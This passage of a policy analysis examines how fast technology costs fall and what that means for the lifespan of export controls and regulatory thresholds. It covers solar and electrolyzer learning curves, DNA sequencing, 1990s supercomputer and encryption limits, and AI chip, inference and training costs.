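The study's choice between shared and separate learning curves can also mislead anyone forecasting the effect of a divided market. One design, which uses a solid membrane, has a past total of only about 1 gigawatt, while all designs together have about 24. Halving that design's cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about 9 gigawatts and $3 billion of spending on its own curve, but about $60 billion on the shared curve. Separate curves make the forecast cost fall much faster because a small total is easier to double than a large one.

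Counting past production separately makes sense for two designs that have always been different, but not for an industry that a new trade barrier has just divided. Both sides still know what they learned before the split, so a forecaster should divide only future production between them. Suppose the world has made 100 units and makes 10 more each year, half of them on each side of the barrier. Each side's experience then grows from 100 by 5 a year, or 5 percent instead of 10, so learning slows by half. If the forecaster credited each side with only its own 50 past units, experience would still appear to grow by 10 percent, and the barrier would appear to have no effect.

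### DNA sequencing and synthesis

None of these adjustments would have helped forecast the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell sharply when laboratories adopted a new kind of machine. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost per human genome at its large sequencing centers fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, or by about 35 percent a year. Around the start of 2008, the centers switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. By October 2008 the cost was about $340,000, and two years later it was about $29,000. The decline then slowed. The cost fell from about $1,200 in late 2015 to about $500 in 2022, or by about 12 percent a year.

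Moore's law forecasts would have been too late or too early, depending on the years used to fit the trend. Extending the 2001–2007 trend would have put the $1,200 genome in about 2028, more than 12 years after it arrived. Extending the trend from late 2007 to late 2010 would have put the $500 genome around the end of 2012, nearly ten years too early. The late forecast is worse for a regulator, because a control designed to last until 2028 would have been useless for most of the time it was in force.

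It is hard to say whether Wright's law would have done better. Lafond and colleagues dropped sequencing from their comparison because they had no production data. The number of genomes sequenced grew enormously once sequencing became cheap, so a curve fitted afterward might match the data well. But the new machines caused much of that growth, so a forecaster in 2007 would have had to predict the machines in order to predict production.

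The series also measures costs at large centers that kept their machines busy. It spreads the price of a machine over many genomes and leaves out the cost of the research that produced the machine. An actor who wanted to sequence only a few genomes and couldn't use someone else's machine would have paid far more per genome.

DNA synthesis, or making DNA to order, became cheaper more slowly than sequencing. Commercial prices for synthetic genes fell from roughly $10 per base pair, the basic unit of DNA length, around 2000 to roughly 10 cents by the late 2010s. This hundredfold drop averaged about 23 percent a year. Over a similar period, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of tens of thousands. Although both technologies handle DNA and often serve the same laboratories, using the price trend of one to forecast the other would have produced an error of several hundredfold.

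### Progress before any sales

The new sequencing machines took years to develop before they produced many genomes. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, looked for clearer examples and found 13 technologies that improved substantially before commercial production. Researchers improved them by creating new materials, changing the process for making those materials and shrinking the devices.

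Wright's law can't describe such a period because, with no production, Z₀ is zero and can't double. Moore's law can still be fitted to laboratory results, though a record-breaking prototype may be far from an affordable product. These cases mean that a regulator who bans production might not stop a technology from improving.

Defenders of Wright's law can reply that research is a form of experience. Scientists who build a hundred prototypes learn from each one, even if they sell none. Sales also influence how much research companies do. McNerney and colleagues mention the argument that cumulative production indicates how much profit a technology could make, and so how hard people will work to improve it. The electrolyzer study similarly argues that without steady sales, manufacturers of membrane stacks would have little reason or money to find ways of using less platinum and iridium in them.

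This reply is plausible, and the solar history supports it, but it makes Wright's law harder to use because hardly anyone has a full count of experiments, whereas solar panels can be counted. Replacing production with a measure of research may not fix the formula either. It still broke down in the 2016 work by Magee and others mentioned earlier, which used yearly patent counts. Patents are a crude measure, since many are worthless and companies keep some discoveries secret, and a yearly count is different from a cumulative one. Still, if research is the experience that matters, Wright's law should have done better than it did.

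To slow progress, a restriction may have to cover research as well as sales. If companies fund research from sales, closing their market will slow progress even if the ban doesn't restrict laboratories. If governments fund it, or if the useful discoveries come from another industry, as purified silicon did for solar power, research will continue and the ban will stop only the product.

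## Past export limits that depended on a cost forecast

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers and strong encryption, and each limit could last only while computing stayed expensive. Officials and their critics published forecasts of when the limits would stop working, which we can now compare with what happened. All of the forecasts extrapolated trends over time rather than using Wright's law.

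### A moving limit on fast computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Manufacturers around the world then began making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Officials now needed a threshold to separate ordinary computers from supercomputers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, recounts how often officials changed it. The first published proposal, in 1988, set the threshold at the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

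From 1991 the limits used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer's rating combined the speed of its processors with the length of the numbers they handled. It described only the hardware, so two machines with the same rating could perform very differently on a real problem.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, as defined with Japan |
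| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, as defined with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in Russia, China and similar countries |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the same countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group of countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same group of countries |

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the 1996 rules, which sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licenses, while countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism could buy almost nothing. The later figures in the table apply to the third tier, which included Russia, China and India. The 2000 figure comes from a Commerce Department chapter, *High Performance Computers* (2002), and the last increase, from 85,000 to 190,000, comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

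### The lower bound of controllability

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the Stanford study. Goodman and colleagues looked for computers so easy to get that no realistic effort could keep them from a determined foreign buyer. They defined the "lower bound of controllability" as the performance of the best such computer or the best one that foreign countries of concern could build themselves, whichever was faster. A limit below this bound would burden exporters without denying anyone much.

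Military uses set the upper bound. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do a given job. They found a cluster of research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a cluster of military operations starting at about 10,000. These minimums tend to fall over time because better algorithms do the same job with less computing. Export controls can no longer prevent a use once the lower bound rises above that use's minimum.

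The lower bound depended on a machine's price, but also on its size, age and ease of upgrading, how many the maker had sold, and whether dealers sold it. One Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could buy the small version, which was below the export limit, and add processors later without telling the manufacturer. The company had sold several thousand machines of this general type, many through dealers.

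Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once makers had sold many units and a second-hand market had formed. The bound for 1997 therefore came from machines introduced in 1995. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and over 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The Stanford method used both time and the number of units sold. It assumed that higher sales make computers harder to track, but its projection didn't make computers improve faster or cost less to make if sales rose, so it was not a hybrid of Moore's law and Wright's law like Nordhaus's. Goodman and colleagues expected a growing market to push prices down, but they didn't put that into a formula.

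A control that reduced sales might keep machines traceable for longer, even if their cost fell exactly as forecast. But most sales were in rich countries that needed no license, so export controls could do little to limit the number sold.

### How the computer forecasts turned out

GAO found no empirical evidence in the study for its central conclusion, that computers at these levels were uncontrollable. The study said the cost of tracking machines had become intolerable but never calculated it. Its estimate of how many units are too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. It didn't examine what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had requested that analysis. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at twice that or more.

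The Commerce Department replied that GAO was using an outdated test, which asked whether buyers could get comparable machines from foreign suppliers. By that test the controls still worked in 1998. GAO estimated that China's own computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and one US official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. Japanese and German makers, the main foreign competitors, worked under similar export controls. But Goodman and colleagues were mostly worried about American machines escaping the controls through dealers and resale, which the test didn't measure.

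The evidence on leaks is mixed. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that exported machines had been illegally upgraded. But 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally after the 1996 change, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

Goodman and colleagues' forecast that computers rated at 7,500 MTOPS would become uncontrollable by 1997 is hard to judge. About 85 percent of the fast computers that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, which suggests that faster ones were not yet common. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and nobody could have controlled those. Computers at the forecast level had certainly become uncontrollable by then, but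 the records don't show when.

The projection was also cautious compared with the trend in chips. Going from about 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999 means doubling every two and a half years, while doubling every 18 months would have brought performance to 36,000. Goodman and colleagues projected that the bound would exceed 16,000, so a higher outcome wouldn't contradict them, but an official who treated 16,000 as the expected value would have set the limit too low.

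An earlier study recommended reviewing the computer export limits at least every 12 months, but after January 1996 the executive branch did not change them until it announced new ones in July 1999. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, it grows fivefold in that time. A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), became much of the basis for the 1999 changes. According to GAO, it discussed a proposal to license each computer according to the highest performance its owner could upgrade it to, which would remove the concern about upgrades after export.

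Officials raised the limit for the third tier fourfold between January 1996 and August 2000, or one doubling every 28 months. They then raised it almost sevenfold in the next 17 months, much faster than computing became cheaper. IT World Canada reported that the administration had told Congress to expect a flood of fast computers in early 2002, mainly systems that could hold 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The new limit thus depended on a forecast about one product and on how many processors manufacturers would put in each computer. GAO's August 2002 review was subtitled "More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls".

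By 2004, 16 to 32 new desktops had a combined nominal power of 190,000 MTOPS. The 1995 study cites evidence that about 16 linked workstations could match more tightly integrated machines on many applications, though not on problems such as weather prediction, in which processors constantly exchange data. There was no approved method for rating such a cluster in MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, had adopted a different measure.

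### Key lengths as bets on the price of computing

Forecasts about encryption are easier to score because they predict the cost of a precisely defined job. An encryption key is a string of bits, and an attacker who knows no shortcut must try possible keys until one makes the message readable. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the attacker has to try half of them on average, so each additional bit doubles the work.

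If the price of computing halves every D years, an extra bit therefore protects a message for D more years. Suppose a key of n₀ bits is just long enough to defeat an attacker's budget today. To stay safe for T years, a key needs

n = n₀ + T/D

bits. This is the Moore's law formula for the time to a threshold cost, with the attacker's budget as B. Anyone who chooses a key length is betting on the future price of computing.

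In the mid-1990s, the US government generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. It allowed 56-bit keys for some uses, such as financial transactions, with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher it had adopted in 1977. Limits like these let a well-funded intelligence agency read messages, and they protect users from criminals and business rivals only while those groups can't afford to search for the key.

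*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long it would take to find an encryption key by trying every possible one with equipment available in late 1995. The cheapest specialized equipment it considered was the field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can reconfigure for different tasks. Custom chips are much faster for the same money, but the buyer has to pay for their design and order them in quantity.

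| Attacker's budget | Equipment | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

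An attacker who kept programmable chips busy for three years would pay about eight cents to break each 40-bit key. Two French students had just broken such a key at no cost by running idle university computers for a few days, so the export limit for mass-market software had failed before anyone published a forecast about it.

Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given cost would double every 18 months. That is an m of 0.46, the same rate Moore forecast in 1965 for the cost of components. It gives a little more than 13 doublings over 20 years, which they rounded up to 14 bits. They considered 75 bits necessary in 1995, so they recommended at least 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They also predicted that in ten years, $10,000 would be enough to find a DES key in less than a week.

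### How the key-length forecasts turned out

That prediction came close. In 2006, *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA* described a machine with 120 programmable chips that cost less than $10,000 to build and found a DES key in under nine days on average. *Lightweight Cipher Resistivity against Brute-Force Attack* later gave the machine's time as 6.4 days.

Halving every 18 months for ten years would have cut the average search from 556 days to five and a half. The actual average was nine days, 1.6 times as long, so the forecast was about one year early. The cost of a search actually halved about every 20 months. American consumer prices also rose by roughly a third over the decade, so $10,000 in 1995 was worth about $13,000 in 2006. A $13,000 budget would have cut the average search to about a week.

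The forecast was off by a factor of 1.6 before adjusting for inflation, which is less than the method's expected error. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 years of data on a technology improving this fast, Farmer and Lafond's original error formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 in log cost, or a factor of four. This single result doesn't show that the next forecast will be as accurate.

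The estimate for custom chips was much less accurate. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine to break DES for less than $250,000. US officials had claimed that decrypting a single message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because the machine, which tested 88 billion keys a second, had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) puts the cost at $220,000 and the average search at 4.5 days.

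According to the 1996 table, $220,000 worth of custom chips would find a key in about four hours. EFF's real machine took 26 times as long, even though its builders benefited from two and a half more years of progress. Dr. Dobb's Journal calls earlier predictions of the falling cost "dead-on", which overstates their accuracy. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a paper design for a machine that would find a key in three and a half hours for under a million dollars. With EFF's budget, a machine of that design would take about 16 hours at 1993 prices.

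Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Blaze and colleagues priced custom chips at $10 each and noted that design would add a large expense. EFF paid for a whole working machine and built only one. At 18 months per halving, costs take seven years to fall by a factor of 26. The error was in the starting cost, so changing the trend would not have fixed it.

The costs of the two machines that people actually built also suggest a slower trend than a halving every 18 months. Averaging one key a day would have taken about $1 million of equipment with EFF's design and about $90,000 with the 2006 design. That is an 11-fold fall in eight years, or one halving every 2.3 years. The comparison is rough, since the earlier machine used custom chips and the later one didn't, but it is a reason not to assume that the halving time is always 18 months.

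Lenstra and Verheul (1999), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, turned the method into a table of key lengths for every year to 2040. They assumed that DES was adequate for business until 1982 and that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. They also let attackers' budgets double every ten years, in line with the American economy. The threshold cost B then rises while the cost of an attack falls, and the required key grows by

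1/1.5 + 1/10 = 0.77 bits a year

Starting from 56 bits in 1982, this gives 70 bits in 2000, 86 in 2020 and 101 in 2040. Budget growth accounts for only about an eighth of the increase. A regulator who ignored budget growth would forecast an event 20 years away about three years too late.

Lenstra and Verheul put the key length needed in 1995 at 66 bits, nine fewer than Blaze and colleagues did. Both used the same trend, so the gap comes entirely from differences in the attackers they considered and the safety margin they wanted. At 18 months per bit, the gap equals 13.5 years.

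Lenstra and Verheul's dates are also hard to score, because they mark when a key stops being prudent rather than when someone will break it, but we can test the costs behind them. They estimated that a one-day attack on DES in 1982 would cost about $40 million. Halving that every 18 months gives about $24,000 in 1998, when matching that speed with EFF's equipment would have cost about $1 million. The actual cost was therefore about eight years behind the rule. Lenstra and Verheul described their budgets as minimums, and a low estimate errs on the side of caution for someone protecting a secret. But it could lead a regulator trying to keep a capability scarce to give up a useful control eight years too soon.

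They treated progress in algorithms separately. For RSA, a widely used cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, they expected better methods to halve the required computation every 18 months. They expected the price of computing to halve at the same rate, so the cost of an attack would halve every nine months. A forecast based only on hardware prices would double the predicted wait for an attack to fall to a given cost.

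In 1999 the Wassenaar Arrangement still required export licenses for many products with keys longer than 64 bits. According to Lenstra and Verheul's table, 64 bits had stopped being adequate in the early 1990s. Fixed limits on key length and computer speed both get harsher over time. Under a key-length limit, the product that a firm can freely export protects its users less each year, and a speed limit covers more ordinary machines each year.

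### Whether civilian demand explains the result

A simple time trend did reasonably well for programmable chips, probably because civilian demand drove their improvement and export controls barely affected the industry that made them. According to the Stanford study, the world spent about $75 billion a year on personal computers in the mid-1990s and $30 billion on low- and mid-range workstations, compared with $2.5 billion on parallel computers in 1994. Developing and manufacturing a processor cost billions of dollars. Only the personal computer and workstation markets were large enough to recover that cost, so makers of fast computers used the same chips. Encryption controls affected chip production even less, because they restricted software.

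Wright's law gives nearly the same forecast as the time trend in these conditions. Suppose export controls had permanently removed 1 percent of all chip production. With an exponent of 0.85, the value Lafond and colleagues found for transistors, chips would have cost 0.9 percent more. If costs halve every 18 months, chips would have reached a given price about a week later. Removing 10 percent would have caused a delay of about ten weeks. The controls were far too small to separate the two forecasts, so the success of the time trend is not evidence against Wright's law.

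If this explanation is right, progress should have been less steady where producers depended on a small domestic market, as Soviet computer makers did. They had built their own multiprocessor machines for Soviet customers since the 1960s, but when the Soviet economy collapsed, those customers could no longer pay. Production of one of the fastest Russian designs ended after four units, and the institute behind it largely stopped developing such machines. By 1998 observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. This fits the explanation, but the collapse took away research money and engineers as well as orders, so lost production may not have been the cause.

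India offers some evidence that export controls had an effect. The United States let India's weather bureau have a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machines from Western processors that anyone could buy, and by 1992 they had one with a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. In 1998, US officials still rated India's computers at about 2,000 MTOPS, roughly the same level, though India had refused to let them test the machines.

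If that rating is right, cheap chips were not enough. Goodman and colleagues explain that the difficult parts of a parallel computer are the software that divides up the work and the connections between processors, and that newcomers also got technical information about new chips later than established firms did. India could benefit from falling chip prices but had to gain its own experience building whole systems. Controls on complete computers may therefore have delayed India somewhat, even though they did not affect chip prices.

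The computer and encryption cases are also not fully independent, because both forecasts relied on the same chip industry during the same period. In the solar industry, a time trend failed once demand accelerated after 2001. A control on a young industry could push production just as far below its trend, and none of the forecasts from the 1990s tested that.

### Numerical limits on AI

Current limits on AI chips are much like the old ones on computers. Since 2023, US export rules have rated chips by total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers involved. The Commerce Department initially set the main limit at 4,800. The limit does not rise automatically as chips improve, so changing it requires a new rule. In January 2026 the department issued a rule for China allowing case-by-case review of chips rated below 21,000 that also met a limit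 on memory speed.

Three other rules set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model, and none ties its threshold to the price of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That number is fixed, but the European Commission can amend it as hardware and algorithms improve. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, uses 10²⁶ operations and requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirement, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

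A US rule published in January 2025 came closest to adjusting automatically. It would have controlled exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open models, whose parameters anyone could download. The exemption would have covered more models as open models improved, much as the Stanford study recommended that computer limits follow what buyers could already get. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

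Raising a limit as computing gets cheaper makes sense when the aim is to avoid restricting technology that can no longer be controlled. It makes less sense for a rule that requires developers to take precautions with powerful models. Cheaper computing lets more developers train models above 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't make those models safer. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a regulator would have to lower the limit to keep covering that capability.

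## The falling price of computing and AI

How long a limit on AI stays useful depends on three costs, which people often confuse. The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given number of operations on a chip. Training cost is what a developer spends to train a model to a given level of ability. Running cost is what a user pays to have a model of that ability do a task.

The price of computation feeds into the other two:

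training cost = price per operation × operations needed to train the model

running cost = price per operation × operations needed for the task × seller's markup

Training cost is the price per operation times the number of operations, so the exponential rates at which the two fall can be added. If the price per operation falls at a rate of 0.4 a year and better algorithms cut the number of operations needed at a rate of 1.1 a year, training cost falls at a rate of 1.5 a year, or about 4.5-fold each year.

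An export control on chips raises the price of computation for the buyers it excludes, who have to use worse chips or pay smugglers. A rule that only licensed developers may train powerful models works until unlicensed groups can afford to train them. If anyone can download a model's parameters, excluded groups only have to pay to run the model, not to train it.

Running a model for longer can also replace some training. A model often does better when it works through a problem at greater length, so a group with a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by spending more on each answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, judges that this is often more efficient than more training for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer. But more training also lets a model do tasks that it could not do before, however long it ran.

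### Chips and memory

In the data Lafond and colleagues used, transistor prices fell by 39 percent a year and memory prices by 36 percent. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the price of computation as a whole fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in roughly 60 years from 1940. That is a fall of about 34 to 37 percent a year, or a halving every 18 to 20 months. The series ends in 2001, so it doesn't cover the chips that now run AI.

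Progress in AI chips is harder to measure because a chip's operations per second are a poor guide to the work it can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The same number of operations could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A control that rates chips by operations per second would miss that gain, much as the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s missed large differences between computers.

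A shortage raised memory prices in 2026, as a silicon shortage had raised solar prices in the 2000s. Neither law would have predicted these increases. During a shortage, the price depends more on what buyers will pay than on what a chip costs to make, so a restriction can last longer even if chip technology improves as fast as before.

### The cost of reaching a fixed score

The cost of running AI has fallen much faster than chip prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by Epoch that used five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Epoch calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over the past three years. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In natural logarithms, the rate is about 2.6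 a year, six times the historical rate for computation.

One of their examples shows a faster fall in cost. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months, so a regulator shouldn't treat this example as typical.

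Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on the games. The decline wasn't always steady. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecaster looking only at that benchmark in early 2026 would have expected almost no decline. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

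The decline also slows over time. The cost of a given level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. If the logarithmic rate of decline drops linearly over those two years, from 1.08 to 0.39 a quarter, the cost falls about 350-fold in total. A forecaster who extended the initial rate would expect a fall of about 5,600-fold, making the forecast cost 16 times too low.

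The table turns this into dates. It assumes that the decline stays at 32 percent a quarter after the second year.

| Fall in cost needed | Forecast from the initial rate | Forecast from the average rate (13-fold a year) | Date with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 13 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 1,000-fold | 19 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| 10,000-fold | 26 months | 43 months | 50 months |

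The initial rate always gives a date that is too early, by three months for a hundredfold fall and by two years for a ten-thousandfold fall. For a hundredfold fall, the average rate gives a date nearly six months too late, because a newly reached capability gets cheaper faster than average. A regulator who relied on the average would overestimate the time left.

Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early drop in price comes from a shrinking markup. A group that runs its own copy of a model doesn't pay the markup, so its costs would start lower and fall more slowly than the benchmark prices.

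Prices can also be below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, expected the trend to be much flatter if it included the losses that investors cover at AI companies. This matters for a forecast because subsidies can end. Still, an excluded actor who can buy from a subsidized seller gets the low price for as long as it lasts. Another reader pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and human approval, which may get cheaper much more slowly than benchmark answers.

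At these rates, even a large rise in chip prices would cause only a short delay. If a shortage or export control doubled the price of computation and sellers passed on the whole increase, running costs would return to their old level in about three months at the average rate of decline, or in a little over five months for a capability that had been available for two years.

### Why a price index falls more slowly

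*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in the prices that AI companies advertise. It combined 21,024 posted prices per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) with a scale of model capability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. An index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell at a rate of only 0.07 a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

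This method, a matched-model index, misses most of the progress because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much and instead release a better one at a similar price. American statisticians had the same problem with microprocessors. After the posted prices of existing chips stopped falling, the official index understated the decline in quality-adjusted prices.

Zhu therefore also estimated a quality-adjusted index from the regression

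log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

where β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how price changes when capability stays the same. This index fell at 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

All of that decline came from better models. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, but average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations. On a typical date, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 75 percent more per token. By July 2026, buyers therefore paid about the same average price for models that would have cost more than twice as much 18 months earlier.

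A forecast depends heavily on which measure of price is used. A hundredfold fall in price takes less than two years at Epoch's rate, nine years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, and 66 years at the matched-model rate. The 95 percent interval for Zhu's rate gives a range of five to 42 years.

Epoch tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averaged over all the models on sale. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year (a rate of 1.6 to 2.3). When they included all the models, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

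How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. In the same study, models in the highest group on GPQA Diamond became 31 times cheaper each year, while those in the lowest group became only 1.7 times cheaper, a rate of 0.53, which is about the same as Zhu's average. A regulator concerned with advanced capabilities should expect a decline closer to the higher figure, at least at first.

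But Zhu's figures don't fully support this explanation. Even the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile of capability fell at only 0.84 a year. That is a price per token, whereas Epoch also counted savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so the index can't test the 13-fold figure. Zhu's data also don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

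Weighting models by usage may close more of the gap. For 56 models on one online marketplace in 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell at a rate of 1.94 a year without weights and 3.07 with them. This suggests that buyers moved toward the models whose prices fell fastest, although the sample is small and covers only one year.

The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty in Zhu's main estimate of 0.51. Six of the benchmarks behind the capability scale showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models but lowered the rate to between 0.34 and 0.38. With all the benchmarks included, other ways of handling measurement error gave rates as high as 0.89. Adding August 2026, whose prices came from a different source, raised the main estimate to 0.73.

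The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short period can't support a forecast.

For a restriction, the lowest price matters more than the average, because an excluded actor will look for the cheapest model that can do the job. Epoch's study and *The Price of Progress* are therefore the better guides to the threshold date, although neither measures whether a model can do the particular task that worries the regulator.

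*The Price of Progress* also roughly breaks down the decline by cause. Anyone can run a model whose parameters are public, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues took the price trend for these models, removed the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, that is between half and two thirds of the total decline. The rest came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A control on chips therefore directly affects only a minor part of the decline, though it may also slow research on algorithms.

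The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose over the same period, because the best models were larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. Excluded actors who need last year's capability can now get it far more cheaply, but the cost may never fall for those who need to keep up with the best models.

### Training costs depend on scale

Researchers have usually described progress in training with a single yearly rate. For example, Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell about 2.8-fold every year.

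Small developers seem to have gained much less than that. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

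They then compared an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this pattern to the typical size of notable models' training runs in 2023 gave the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better way of dividing computation between the size of a model and the amount of training data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could reconstruct.

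At small scale, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. If so, a capability that needs only a small training run would get cheaper mostly through cheaper chips. One that needs a very large run could get cheaper much faster, but only for developers who can afford such runs.

The rate also depends on the starting point. If developers add "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model for each token, to ever larger Transformers, the models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Developers have already switched from LSTMs to Transformers, so a regulator can't assume that the savings from that switch will happen again for a capability that today's Transformers already have.

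These results rely on extrapolation from experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters. The estimates for 2023 are for training runs about a million times larger than the smallest runs used to fit the trend. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out most improvements in training data. It cites an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. So algorithmic progress since 2023 may have been much faster than the comparison between Transformers suggests.

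Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that growing computation, rather than time, may have driven most of the measured progress. Spending on computation grew so steadily that the two explanations are hard to separate. The computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while the reconstructed efficiency grew 2.1-fold. Sahal's identity then gives an exponent of about 0.53, or a saving of 31 percent with each doubling of training computation. If the link is causal, halving the growth rate of computation would also halve that of efficiency.

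But the causation may run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models of how algorithms, A, and training computation, T, produce capability, C. In the usual one,

C = A × T

so a better algorithm helps a developer of any size. In an extreme version of dependence on scale,

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and improving the algorithm further adds nothing. Raising T to 20 quadruples capability. A cut in computation would therefore do far more damage here than in the usual model.

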